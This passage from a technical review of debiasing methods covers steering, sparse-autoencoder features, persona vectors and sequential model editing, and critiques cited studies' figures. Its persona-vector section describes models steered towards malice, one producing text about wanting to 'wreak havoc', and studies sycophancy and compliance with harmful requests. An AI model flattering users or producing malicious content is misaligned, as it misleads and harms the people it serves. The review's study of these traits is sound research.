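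Every prompt contained one of four instructions not to discriminate. These instructions seemed to work in a simple version of the task, where the four open models showed differences of about 2 percentage points or less. Karvonen and Marks then added details that an employer might supply, including the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from Meta's careers page. The racial difference in Mistral Small 24B rose to 11 points, and differences of 6 to 9 points appeared in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

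These differences favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men, and they persisted when Karvonen and Marks cut the passages about diversity from Meta's text. Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the differences, but they returned when the prompt also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The written reasoning never mentioned race or gender, even for 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender.

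*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) similarly found that an instruction to be gender-neutral made no meaningful difference. The study used 60 résumés in a Japanese format, and all five models it tested favoured women.

For the internal edit, Karvonen and Marks computed race and gender directions from short synthetic descriptions of decisions, then applied centring at every token and layer. They also divided each component of the difference between groups by its standard deviation, which reduced the damage to the Gemma-3 models. The adjusted direction no longer lines up exactly with the difference between the group averages, so some of that difference can remain. The edit therefore doesn't have LEACE's guarantee against linear classifiers.

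The edit still brought the differences below 2.5 points in every setting tested, and usually below 1. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership of an alumni network, either at Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black institutions, or at Georgetown or Emory. The researchers had computed the directions from explicit signals of race, so the models seem to represent race similarly whatever the clue. Karvonen and Marks cite a less successful attempt by Nguyen and Tan, who removed race from two smaller models and roughly halved the bias, but found that the edit transferred poorly between prompt templates.

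The edit lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by less than half a point in Mistral Small 24B and Gemma-2 27B, by 1.1 points in Gemma-3 27B and by 3.7 points in Gemma-3 12B. In early tests, simply removing the direction left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers, possibly because their activations are unusually large.

The edit also changed how many candidates some models accepted. The average acceptance rate moved by at most 1.8 points in the simple setting, but in the realistic one it fell from 39.7% to 32.9% in Mistral and rose from 53.5% to 67.0% in Gemma-3 12B. Karvonen and Marks attribute these shifts mainly to the correction of bias, but that can't easily explain the rise in Gemma-3 12B. If a model accepts two equally large groups at rates 12 points apart, about the largest average gap they found, then moving both groups to a rate between the two changes the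 average by at most 6 points. Correcting gaps of that size for both race and gender would change it by at most 12 points, but it rose by 13.5. The edit probably also made the model more likely to accept candidates in general.

Hiring suits this kind of edit because a screener has no legitimate use for a candidate's gender. DAMA had to preserve the gender of words like "actress", but Karvonen and Marks could neutralise gender altogether. They say they aim to stop demographic attributes from influencing decisions, and they accept that the model may keep its general associations. Because the edit hides the candidate's demographic attributes, it can produce fair decisions without changing what the model associates with men and women.

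Another advantage of centring is that the editor doesn't need to know which group the model favours. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), an audit of 14 models, found that the favoured group has changed over time. OpenAI's 2023 model favoured White candidates by 2.12 points, its 2024 model favoured Black candidates by 0.61 points, and its 2026 model showed no racial gap. An editor who used addition instead would have had to push the first two models in opposite directions.

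Moving activations one way along a direction may have more effect than moving them the other way. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) studied mortgage decisions in which the models approved applicants at equal rates whatever race their names suggested. Moving the activations for White-associated names towards those for Black-associated names changed the decisions, but the opposite move had much less effect.

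### Lower bias scores from fewer answers

Steering can look better than it is on a benchmark that lets the model decline to answer. BBQ (Bias Benchmark for QA) asks questions about people from different groups. In its ambiguous items the text doesn't settle the question, and the right answer is "unknown". In its disambiguated items the text does settle it. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Bias Scores*, point out that the score for ambiguous items is a product:

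ambiguous score = answer rate × (2 × stereotyped share − 1)

The answer rate is how often the model gives an answer other than "unknown", and the stereotyped share is the proportion of those answers that fit the stereotype. Suppose a model answers 90% of the questions and 70% of those answers fit the stereotype. Its score is 0.9 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.36. If steering halves the answer rate, the score drops to 0.18 even though 70% of the model's answers still fit the stereotype.

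Declining to answer is correct when an item is ambiguous, so a model that declines more often on these items has improved. But Li and colleagues found that steering also switched 20.8% of a model's answers to "unknown" on 1,500 disambiguated items, where the text gives the answer.

Their fullest results are for Qwen2.5-7B, where they computed a direction from the difference between stereotyped and other answers. The ambiguous score fell in all 11 categories of bias, by 0.143 on average. The disambiguated score, which ignores "unknown" answers, fell in 8 categories, by only 0.020 on average across all 11. In four of those 8, the score was already slightly below zero, meaning that the model leaned against the stereotype, and it moved further from zero. The disambiguated score moved closer to zero in only 4 of the 11 categories. For religion, it rose from 0.017 to 0.075, while the model's answer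 rate on ambiguous items dropped from 84.5% to 48.5%.

The strength of the edit may have made these effects worse. Li and colleagues subtracted 8 times each activation's component along the direction, which reversed the component and made it seven times as large. Subtracting the component once would have simply removed it.

The direction also seems to have been a poor choice. It was almost at right angles to the one that most directly changes the model's preference between the two groups (the cosine was −0.016), and Li and colleagues conclude that it mainly represents confidence. When they instead computed a direction from the gradients of the answer options, the edit disturbed the answer rate 14 times less and changed the preference 4 times more. So a difference of means can capture something other than what the editor intended, even when the score improves.

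This doesn't happen in every model. In all six categories tested on Llama-3.2-3B, steering left the ambiguous score unchanged and lowered the disambiguated score. An editor could not have predicted from the method's description which result a model would show.

*Shifting Perspectives* (Siddique, Khalid and colleagues, 2025) reports better results for steering, which had the smallest effect on MMLU of the four debiasing methods compared. Vectors computed from BBQ items for eight kinds of bias improved results on BBQ itself by 12.8% on average. The average gain was smaller on two other bias benchmarks, at 8.3% for CLEAR-Bias and only 1% for StereoSet. StereoSet has no "unknown" option, so its much smaller gain would be expected if some of the improvement came from declining to answer. It could equally be because the vectors came from BBQ.

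### Steering with features that a model already has

A difference of means gives one direction for each contrast the editor thinks of. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a very large set of directions, called features, and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. Many features respond to a recognisable topic, so an editor can look through them and pick the ones to change.

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet related to social bias and political views. The researchers added each feature to the model's activations at strengths from −20 to 20. MMLU scores stayed fairly stable for all 29 features at strengths between −5 and 5, but fell sharply beyond that range.

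Within the usable range, the features changed the model's answers, but often not in ways that matched their labels. Raising a feature labelled "gender bias awareness" from −5 to 5 increased the gender bias score on BBQ by 10% and the age bias score by 13%. A feature for opposition to abortion raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 points, while a feature for concern about immigration changed it by only 3.9 points.

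Anthropic attributes the result to the researchers choosing features by the text that activates them, which may not match what the features cause. Causal tracing is similarly limited as a guide to editing.

Two features, "neutrality and impartiality" and "multiple perspectives and balance", did better. Raising either one tended to lower the bias score in all nine BBQ categories. At a strength of 5, the second reduced the age score by 17% and the disability score by 7%. The neutrality feature also slightly lowered accuracy on BBQ, possibly because it made the model answer "unknown" too often. Anthropic's measurements were noisy because the researchers estimated each probability from ten samples. In preliminary tests, prompts could be about as well targeted as features.

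Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) got a cleaner result in *Sparse Feature Circuits* by removing many features at once. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using the activations of Pythia-70M, a very small language model, on short biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender alone. They tested it on a balanced set that included female professors and male nurses.

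Their method, SHIFT, identified the 67 features that contributed most to the classifier's output. The researchers looked at the text that activated each feature and the words it promoted, and judged 55 irrelevant to profession, such as features that promote female-associated language. They set those 55 to zero. In the table, gender accuracy is how often the classifier's output matches the person's gender, so 50% means gender has no influence. The last column gives the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

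| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 neurons removed | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| 55 features removed (SHIFT) | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then further training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

SHIFT with further training did nearly as well as training on balanced data, although its training data still had no female professors or male nurses. It also did much better than removing neurons, even though the researchers chose those neurons using the balanced data. Gender accuracy stayed near 50% after the further training, whereas much of the bias came back when Belrose and colleagues erased gender with LEACE and then refitted a classifier. The two experiments used different models and measures, so the contrast is only suggestive.

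SHIFT also lets a person decide whether each feature is relevant, so she doesn't need labelled data for everything she wants to protect. But the test was a choice between two professions in a tiny model. The sparse autoencoders also left 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations unexplained, and nobody can inspect what they leave out.

### Vectors for character traits

Researchers have applied the same approach to dispositions that matter more directly for safety. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues computed directions for traits including malice, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (inventing facts). A persona vector is a difference of means, but the contrast comes from the model's own behaviour:

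1. The researchers write pairs of system prompts, one asking for the trait and one for its opposite. Among the examples in *Steering at the Source* (2026), one prompt for malice asks for responses "focusing on harming people and causing suffering", and its counterpart asks for ethical and helpful ones.
2. They run the model on the same questions with both prompts, and filter the responses for those that show the intended contrast.
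3. At each layer, they subtract the average activation for responses without the trait from the average for responses with it. As *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes, this gives one vector per layer for each trait.

Adding a vector for malice to a model's activations can greatly change its output. One example in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) starts with a person who discovers a flaw in a system, and the steered model continued with a man eager to "wreak havoc on the entire world". A judge model scored the text 90 out of 100 for evil and 88 for coherence.

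Subtracting a vector after training should suppress the trait, but it can also greatly reduce the model's abilities. Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up Experiments on Preventative Steering*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff. This raised its accuracy on those facts from 6% to 93%, but also made it more likely to invent others, perhaps because a model can't distinguish new facts from false statements when neither appeared in its earlier training. Subtracting enough of the hallucination vector to return invention to its original level lowered accuracy on the new facts to 37% and also reduced the model's MMLU score.

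Their alternative, preventative steering, adds the unwanted vector during training and removes it afterwards. In a simplified example, suppose that fitting the training data requires an activation 3 units along the hallucination direction. If the researchers add those 3 units, training doesn't need to change the weights to produce them, and the activation returns to its usual value once the researchers stop. With preventative steering, the model retained 79% of the new facts when its hallucination score was back at its original level, and its MMLU score hardly changed.

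Preventative steering does change the weights, because it affects what the model learns. It therefore has some of the permanence of a weight edit, but it can't remove a trait without a round of training.

Chen and Arditi measured side effects mainly with MMLU, which doesn't test safety. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) extracted the vectors with the original method and tested whether models still refused harmful requests after training. They trained three models on data that encourages hallucination or sycophancy, with and without preventative steering. Training without steering raised trait expression, a measure of how strongly responses show the trait, to between 89% and 100%. HarmBench, one of their three safety tests, measures how often a model complies with harmful requests.

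| Trait and model | HarmBench compliance, without → with steering | Trait expression with steering |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination, Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% → 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Hallucination, Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% → 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Hallucination, Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% → 6.3% | 70.0% |
| Sycophancy, Llama-3.1-8B | 8.2% → 11.9% | 27.9% |
| Sycophancy, Qwen2.5-7B | 20% → 14% | 59.8% |
| Sycophancy, Qwen2.5-14B | 48% → 48% | 76.4% |

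Steering against hallucination changed refusal much more than it changed hallucination. This made the models safer in this case, though much of the change may only have reversed harm from the training data, which seems to have weakened refusal. Steering against sycophancy had smaller and less consistent effects. In Qwen2.5-14B, compliance on HarmBench stayed the same, but compliance with the unsafe requests in XSTest rose from 42% to 59%. None of these changes showed up in MMLU scores or coherence. Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences may be noise.

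Tang and colleagues steered one layer, whereas Chen and Arditi steered all of them. This difference could explain why so much of the trait survived in the later study, but the studies also used different training data, and Tang and colleagues' data encouraged the traits directly.

### How far steering spreads to other behaviours

*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) measured side effects more systematically. The researchers chose 67 behaviours, such as concision, initiative and refusal, and steered three models of 4 to 12 billion parameters towards each behaviour that responded to steering. A judge model scored the output on all 67. Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs of steered and scored behaviours showed a significant side effect, so steering one behaviour changed 22 to 33 others. The typical change was modest, at 0.20 to 0.25 on a scale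 from 1 to 4, but steering in random directions changed scores by only about 0.007.

In these tests, the cosine of the angle between two directions explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, although directions at right angles might be expected not to interfere. One reason is that the cosine is the same whichever behaviour the editor steers, but side effects can depend on which one is steered. Steering Gemma-3-4B towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. A method that models how the change passes through later layers did better. In 68% to 78% of cases, it correctly predicted whether a major side effect would be an increase or a decrease.

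Persona vectors also don't control all traits equally well. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) audited 53 traits in two open models and found that steering is best at bringing out exaggerated and undesirable styles. Traits that the models show by default have little room to increase. Some of the weakness may come from the steering method. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) compared methods on the persona-vector dataset at equal coherence. In Llama-3.1-8B, a fixed difference of means scored 49.8 on expressing the intended trait, compared with 99.1 for the best learned method.

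*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) benchmarked 23 methods and found that no activation-steering method was more effective than prompting without also having greater side effects overall. In the hiring study, however, prompts failed and the internal edit worked. An instruction to ignore race leaves that information in the model's activations, whereas centring removes most of it, which may explain the different results. Prompting may be better for getting a model to behave in a certain way, and an internal edit may be better for stopping it from using information it has been told to ignore.

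Nearly all of this evidence comes from open models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, so it is weak evidence about today's largest models. Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, is an exception, but it dates from 2024. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, an informal test posted on a forum, found that the range of usable steering strengths narrowed as models got larger. This would be a serious limitation if it holds more widely.

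### One site or many

Several of these successes needed changes at many sites. Karvonen and Marks edited every layer, and Marks and colleagues removed 55 features. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) presents activation capping, which keeps a model close to its usual assistant character by setting a minimum for its activations along one direction. If the minimum is 6, the method raises an activation from 4 to 6 and leaves one at 8 unchanged. The researchers had to apply it at several layers at once to get useful effects. According to *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026), minimums computed from English text don't transfer to other languages in Qwen3-32B.

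On the other hand, addition often works at a single layer. Ong and colleagues used one layer in each model, roughly in the middle, and could reliably steer 47 to 52 of their 67 behaviours. The residual stream carries the added vector to every later layer, so this result doesn't mean that the behaviours are stored in the layer where the vector was added. Wang and Veitch's experiment with randomly chosen heads is another reason not to infer where a behaviour is stored from where an edit works.

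Removing a direction at a single layer is harder than adding one. An added vector only has to reach the layers that use it, but layer 15 may recompute gender after an edit removes it at layer 10, using remaining traces of a first name or a women's college. Editing every layer removes the signal each time it returns. Karvonen and Marks don't report a version that edits fewer layers, so their results don't show how many layers needed editing.

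The evidence suggests that correcting one entry in one layer is not enough to change a disposition. It gives some support to a weaker version of surgical editing, which makes a small, exactly specified change wherever the signal appears. This works best when the model has no legitimate use for the signal, as with race in a hiring decision. Sycophancy is harder to edit out because a helpful model needs the signals that produce it, such as what the user believes and wants.

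## Rewordings and repeated edits

Anyone who edits stereotypes out of a model's weights needs each edit to still work when someone rewords the sentence, and needs to make many edits, because a model has many stereotypes and its users find them one at a time. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested both requirements in *Potential and Challenges of Model Editing for Social Debiasing*. Their early benchmark used two models that are now old, LLaMA-2 7B and GPT2-XL, but nobody seems to have repeated it with newer editing methods.

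They compared seven methods, including ROME and MEMIT. FT fine-tunes one layer on each edit in turn, and FT-L does the same but limits how far any weight can move. MEND trains small editor networks, as BiasEdit later did. SERAC and IKE leave the model's weights unchanged. SERAC stores the edits in a separate memory, and IKE puts examples of the edit into the prompt.

### Turning a stereotype into an edit

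ROME needs a prompt that contains a subject, and a target that follows the prompt. Yan and colleagues made these by splitting StereoSet sentences after the first mention of the subject. For example, "The guitarist looked so nerdy playing for the audience" becomes the prompt "The guitarist" and the target "looked so nerdy playing for the audience". The stereotyped sentence has "cool" in place of "nerdy". The edit raises the probability of the target, and it succeeds if the model then assigns a higher probability to the "nerdy" sentence than to the "cool" one.

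They kept only pairs where the model already preferred the stereotyped sentence. For LLaMA-2, this left 929 pairs to edit: 393 on race, 379 on professions, 113 on gender and 44 on religion.

An edit succeeds here if it reverses the model's preference, whereas FAST and BiasEdit aim to remove the preference. After perfect editing, the model would therefore have a stereotype score of 0 on these pairs, not 50. In one of the paper's examples, LLaMA-2 prefers "Arab people are rich" to "Arab people are poor", so a successful edit would make it prefer the second sentence.

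The targets average 9.7 tokens, compared with one or two for a typical fact. Longer targets are harder to edit because most of their words have nothing to do with the stereotype. The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so an editor that trains on the target can raise its probability just as much by doubling the probability of "looked" as by doubling that of "nerdy". Making "looked so" more likely helps both sentences equally, so part of the change to the weights goes into words that don't distinguish them.

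### Single edits and reworded sentences

In the first experiment, Yan and colleagues made each edit separately, starting from the original model. They checked locality with one unrelated fact per edit, such as which company made DiskCopy (Apple). The table gives their results for LLaMA-2 7B, in percent. The last two columns are their measures of generality.

| Method | Edit succeeds | Unrelated answer unchanged | Forward | Backward |
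|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 0.00 | 100.00 | 14.75 | 0.00 |
| FT | 40.04 | 97.25 | 44.03 | 1.72 |
| FT-L | 3.78 | 98.57 | 20.86 | 0.00 |
| MEND | 91.71 | 96.73 | 81.38 | 6.24 |
| ROME | 95.80 | 97.38 | 94.62 | 4.95 |
| MEMIT | 94.19 | 98.82 | 88.16 | 3.12 |
| SERAC | 99.25 | 99.62 | 97.95 | 2.80 |
| IKE | 100.00 | 74.32 | 100.00 | 0.00 |

Most methods can reverse the model's preference on one pair with little damage to unrelated facts. But the locality test is narrow. It would detect general damage but not a change in how the model describes other musicians.

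The methods did less well on GPT2-XL. ROME succeeded on 82.27% of pairs, while Meng and colleagues reported 100% for facts in the same model. MEMIT succeeded on 39.77% and MEND on 0%. The FT-L figures for the two models are identical to the second decimal place, so one set is probably a copying error.

To measure generality, Yan and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write three paraphrases of each sentence. One paraphrase of the "nerdy" sentence is "The guitarist appeared geeky while performing for the crowd", and in one paraphrase of the "cool" sentence the guitarist seems "incredibly suave". An edit succeeds on the forward measure if the edited sentence itself, with "nerdy", is more probable than all three paraphrases of the stereotyped one. It succeeds on the backward measure if all three paraphrases of the edited sentence are more probable than all three of the stereotyped one.

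ROME scored 94.62% on the first measure and 4.95% on the second. Yan and colleagues conclude that debiasing edits hardly generalise to sentences with the same meaning. This is probably right, but neither measure tests it well.

The forward measure is too easy to satisfy. An edit that makes one exact sentence very probable also makes it more probable than every alternative, whether or not the stereotype weakens, so the forward scores mostly duplicate the success rates.

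The backward measure is very strict. A model with no preference between cool and nerdy guitarists that ranked the six paraphrases at random would score 5%, because only one of the 20 possible top threes is made up entirely of sentences about nerdy guitarists. (The paper's description in words suggests that the original stereotyped sentence may also be included in the ranking, which would lower the figure to about 3%.) The true figure may be higher, because paraphrases of the same sentence share words and won't rank quite randomly. Even so, a model that ROME had freed of the stereotype could score about as badly as ROME did.

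The low backward scores show that the reversed preference holds only for one sentence. If the edit had made the model associate guitarists with nerdiness in general, the score would be far above 5%. This fits the method, since training on "looked so nerdy" should do little to raise the probability of "appeared geeky". Factual edits carry over to rewordings more easily, because a reworded question about the Eiffel Tower still has the answer "Rome".

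A more informative measure would be how often the edited model still favours the stereotype in reworded pairs that differ only in the group or the attribute. *The Missing Minimal Pair* (2026) describes how to build such pairs. Two language models write up to 20 paraphrases of each stereotype, and the dataset varies the group and the attribute separately, so that "Sleeping kids look charming" has a counterpart about sleeping adults. BiasEdit's synonym test, which had mixed results, changed only the attribute words.

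### What hundreds of edits do to a model

In the second experiment, Yan and colleagues applied the edits to one model one after another, as a company might when users report biased sentences. They tested it after 1, 4, 16, 64, 256 and all 929 edits, repeating the shorter sequences ten times and the longer ones three times. They left out IKE, which supports only single edits.

After hundreds of edits, the success rate on pairs that the editor had already corrected settled at around 40% for every method except SERAC. The edits also damaged unrelated knowledge. With FT, the share of unrelated answers that stayed the same fell from 88.64% after one edit to 29.88% after 16 and 1.36% after all 929. ROME, MEMIT and MEND lasted longer but also did much worse after more than 32 edits.

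The next table shows LLaMA-2's scores on four benchmarks before and after repeated editing. OpenBookQA has science questions with four options. In WinoGrande, the model chooses which of two candidates fits a gap in a sentence. TruthfulQA has questions that invite popular misconceptions.

| Method | CrowS-Pairs | OpenBookQA | WinoGrande | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 66.91 | 31.40 | 69.14 | 38.96 |
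| FT | 47.92 | 13.13 | 49.51 | 48.98 |
| FT-L | 64.78 | 31.33 | 68.56 | 39.14 |
| MEND | 52.69 | 15.20 | 50.72 | 49.14 |
| ROME | 47.47 | 14.53 | 50.07 | 50.04 |
| MEMIT | 42.12 | 14.87 | 50.75 | 48.55 |
| SERAC | 54.46 | 17.60 | 38.74 | 51.93 |

ROME, MEMIT, MEND and FT all reduced LLaMA-2's score on WinoGrande to about 50%, the score expected from guessing between its two options. On OpenBookQA, they reduced its score to well below the 25% expected from guessing. Yan and colleagues describe these losses as a trade-off between helpfulness and bias, which is too mild a description.

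They also say that MEMIT did best on CrowS-Pairs because its score was lowest. But the ideal score is 50, and MEMIT's 42.12 is further from it than every other method's score except FT-L's.

### Damage that looks like debiasing

The losses could themselves explain the apparent reduction in bias. A model too damaged to tell the sentences in a pair apart would choose between them roughly at random, and so seem partly debiased. This is an inference from the published figures; Yan and colleagues neither propose nor test it.

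The inference depends on how they selected the pairs. The original model prefers the stereotyped sentence in every one of them, so its success rate starts at 0% and can only rise. If damage makes the model choose at random on a share d of the pairs and doesn't affect the rest, the success rate becomes d/2. CrowS-Pairs also includes pairs where the model prefers the other sentence, so the same damage would move its score there from 66.9 to 66.9 − 16.9d, which is closer to 50. With d = 0.8, the success rate would be 40% and the CrowS-Pairs score would be 53.4, even though the model had learned nothing about stereotypes.

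The model edited with FT comes close to this description. By the end, FT had changed nearly 99% of the model's unrelated answers, yet its success rate on the pairs it had edited was 40.44%, below the 50% expected by chance.

The same problem affects the evidence that edits transfer between kinds of bias. Yan and colleagues edited the pairs for one kind and tested the model on all four. Most methods reached success rates of about 30% on kinds they hadn't edited, which the paper presents as a sign of the potential of editing. The results for MEMIT are the hardest to interpret that way:

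| MEMIT edits | Race pairs | Gender pairs | Religion pairs | Profession pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 35.11 | 30.09 | 27.27 | 35.62 |
| Gender | 35.88 | 33.63 | 25.00 | 32.98 |
| Religion | 34.10 | 35.40 | 31.82 | 36.15 |
| Profession | 35.88 | 32.74 | 25.00 | 33.25 |

Edits to gender pairs corrected slightly more race pairs than edits to the race pairs themselves did, and edits to religion pairs worked better on gender and professions than edits aimed at those categories. Real transfer should be weaker than the direct effect of an edit, and it seems unlikely that correcting only 44 religion pairs could teach a model more about professions than 379 edits on professions. It is more plausible that a long series of edits on any subject could disturb the model.

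FT-L did the least damage, and its edits also transferred least in all 12 combinations. This fits the same explanation, but FT-L was also poor at making the edits, so there may have been less to transfer.

Random choice doesn't explain all the results. ROME corrected 6 to 9 percentage points more pairs of a given kind after editing that kind than after editing any other, so some direct effect survived. Random choice also can't explain MEMIT's 42.12 on CrowS-Pairs or the scores below chance on OpenBookQA. A damaged model may consistently favor certain options, such as short answers or common words. Damage is largely not a problem for the single edits, since most of those models still answered unrelated questions correctly.

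Transfer could also be harmful, and a test that includes only stereotyped pairs can't detect this. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation* reported in 2025 that several debiasing methods can reduce one kind of bias while making others worse.

Two additions to the experiment would help distinguish debiasing from damage to the model. Yan and colleagues could have included pairs on which the original model preferred the anti-stereotyped sentence. Random damage would push the model towards the stereotype on those pairs about as often as it pushed the model away from the stereotype on the others. Yan and colleagues could also have reported the language-modelling score. Xu and colleagues say an ideal edit should leave this score unchanged, and it would fall to about 50 in a model that chose at random.

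TruthfulQA scores rose after editing, and Yan and colleagues suggest that models may represent truthfulness and bias in connected ways. A simpler explanation is that the edits damaged the models. TruthfulQA's questions tend to elicit popular falsehoods, so a competent model can score lower than one that treats every answer as equally likely. Yan and colleagues don't say which version of the score they use, but a common one measures how much probability a model gives to the true answers in a list of true and false ones. A model that spread its probability evenly would score somewhere near 50. Every method except FT-L produced a score between 48.55 and 51.93 and made the model much worse at science questions. FT-L preserved the model's abilities and raised its TruthfulQA score by only 0.18 points.

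### Choosing which words to edit

Yan and colleagues suspected that long targets were part of the problem, so they tried two ways of shortening them, both with FT.

The first uses simple rules. It finds the opening words that the two sentences share and drops articles, auxiliary verbs, pronouns, prepositions and punctuation from the target. For the guitarist, this should leave roughly "nerdy playing audience". The second uses causal tracing to choose words rather than layers. It adds noise to the subject and keeps the five target tokens whose probability falls most.

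After all 929 edits, the success rate was 71.13% with the rules, 53.18% with causal tracing and 40.44% with the full target. Only the rules did clearly better than the 50% expected from random choice, which is good evidence that narrowing the target helps an edit last through later edits. Causal tracing was a weaker guide than a simple default, as it was when Hase and colleagues used it to choose layers for factual edits.

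Both versions still changed more than nine in ten of the model's unrelated answers. The share that stayed the same rose from 1.36% to 5.67% with tracing and to 8.86% with the rules. The backward measure of generality stayed below 3%.

### Keeping the edits outside the model

SERAC had a success rate of nearly 100% on edited pairs throughout the sequence. It stores each edit in a memory, and a trained classifier predicts whether a new input falls within the scope of a stored edit. If it does, a separate "counterfactual" model answers in place of the main one. New edits leave the earlier entries intact, so damage doesn't build up in the weights.

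SERAC still lowered the OpenBookQA score from 31.4 to 17.6 and the WinoGrande score from 69.14 to 38.74, the largest drop of any method on that test. Since the main model hadn't changed, the classifier must have sent many of these unrelated questions to the counterfactual model. This problem barely showed up on the simple factual prompts that Yan and colleagues used to check locality.

SERAC also generalised poorly. It corrected at least 97.9% of pairs of the kind it had edited but only 20% to 34% of the others, and some of those corrections may again be due to misdirected inputs. Its success is little evidence of whether editing can change a disposition, because SERAC corrects a list of sentences by intercepting them and leaves the main model as stereotyped as before.

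### Longer sequences of factual edits

Researchers have since made much progress on repeated edits to facts. In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that MEMIT and a newer method, AlphaEdit, both broke down on LLaMA3-8B after about 2,000 sequential edits from CounterFact, but that calculating all the edits together still worked at 10,000.

They explain the difference by how far the weights can drift in the worst case. As an invented example, suppose a model has a single weight, every key is 1, and the original knowledge counts as much as one edit. Before each edit, the output is 1 unit short of its target. MEMIT protects the original knowledge but not earlier edits, so each edit adds 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5 to the weight. A method that also protects earlier edits, such as AlphaEdit, adds 1/(t + 1) at edit t. A joint calculation, which measures every shortfall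 from the original weight, changes the weight by a total of t/(t + 1) after t edits.

| Number of edits | Earlier edits ignored | Earlier edits protected | All edits calculated together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 2.02 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 50.00 | 4.20 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 500.00 | 6.49 | 1.00 |

The drift grows in proportion to the number of edits in the second column and with the logarithm of that number in the third, but stays bounded in the last. Liu and colleagues derive an update that applies edits one at a time and produces the same weights as the joint calculation, apart from rounding errors. Debiasing edits may be closer to the worst case than factual edits, because many of them concern the same few groups and push the weights in similar directions.

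Other methods limit the damage by controlling the direction or size of each change. *Energy-Regularized Sequential Model Editing on Hyperspheres* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) presents SPHERE, which removes the part of each change that lies along the main directions of the original weights. *More Edits, More Stable* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents StableEdit, which rescales each edit's gradient using running statistics from all the edits so far, so early edits make later ones more reliable.

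The table gives their results on LLaMA3-8B, in percent. ZsRE and WikiBigEdit are collections of factual questions. Locality here means accuracy on unrelated questions, and the unedited model's score is in brackets.

| Method | Dataset | Number of edits | Edited prompts | Reworded prompts | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPHERE | ZsRE | 15,000 | 90.01 | 84.67 | 45.40 (38.02) |
| SPHERE | CounterFact | 15,000 | 52.89 | 32.07 | 5.01 (18.09) |
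| MEMIT | ZsRE | 20,000 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 1.40 (38.93) |
| StableEdit | ZsRE | 20,000 | 90.61 | 88.38 | 48.23 (38.93) |
| StableEdit | WikiBigEdit | 500,000 | 72.44 | 66.87 | 53.83 (38.87) |

StableEdit also kept the edited model's scores on five language-understanding tests close to the original model's for 30,000 edits. SPHERE preserved LLaMA3-8B's scores on four tests of general ability after 15,000 edits. By comparison, Yan and colleagues' methods damaged LLaMA-2 within a few dozen edits.

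However, the results vary a lot between datasets. SPHERE did well on ZsRE, but on CounterFact only about half of its edits held, fewer than a third still held after rewording, and accuracy on neighbouring facts fell by almost three quarters. *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes GEdit, which protects the directions that carry most of a model's knowledge and relaxes its other constraints when an edit is difficult. GEdit reportedly stayed effective for 10,000 edits on both datasets.

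These methods mostly insert short answers. *ManiEdit* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the stereotype edits because its targets are long passages. It divides each passage at tokens whose keys are unusual compared with ordinary text, on the grounds that changing the output for an unusual key disturbs less of the model's existing knowledge. Like Yan and colleagues' word rules, this selects the parts of a long target that matter most to the edit.

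After 500 sequential edits to Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on three language tests had changed by about a point at most with ManiEdit, but had collapsed with the three rival methods in the same comparison. ManiEdit's edits carried over less consistently to reworded questions. On one set of passages edited into LLaMA3-8B, the similarity between the model's output and the target was almost the same for original and reworded questions (76.22 and 75.80). On another set, based on CounterFact, the similarity fell from 78.50 for original questions to 53.88 for reworded ones.

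None of these newer methods seems to have a published test on stereotypes. Ma and colleagues mention bias mitigation as one use of repeated editing, but they tested StableEdit on factual and medical knowledge. These methods might well keep a model intact through Yan and colleagues' 929 edits, since the mathematics that limits drift doesn't depend on what the edits are about. They are less likely to solve the rewording problem, because each edit still teaches the model one target, and a stereotype about guitarists can appear in sentences that share almost no words with that target.

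## Effects on other groups, and the comparison with training

An edit aimed at gender stereotypes may also weaken or strengthen stereotypes about race, religion or professions. Yan and colleagues tested for such transfer, but their test could hardly detect harm. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation*, by Shireen Chand, Faith Baca and Emilio Ferrara, tested each edited model on a full range of items for four kinds of bias, so it could detect such harm.

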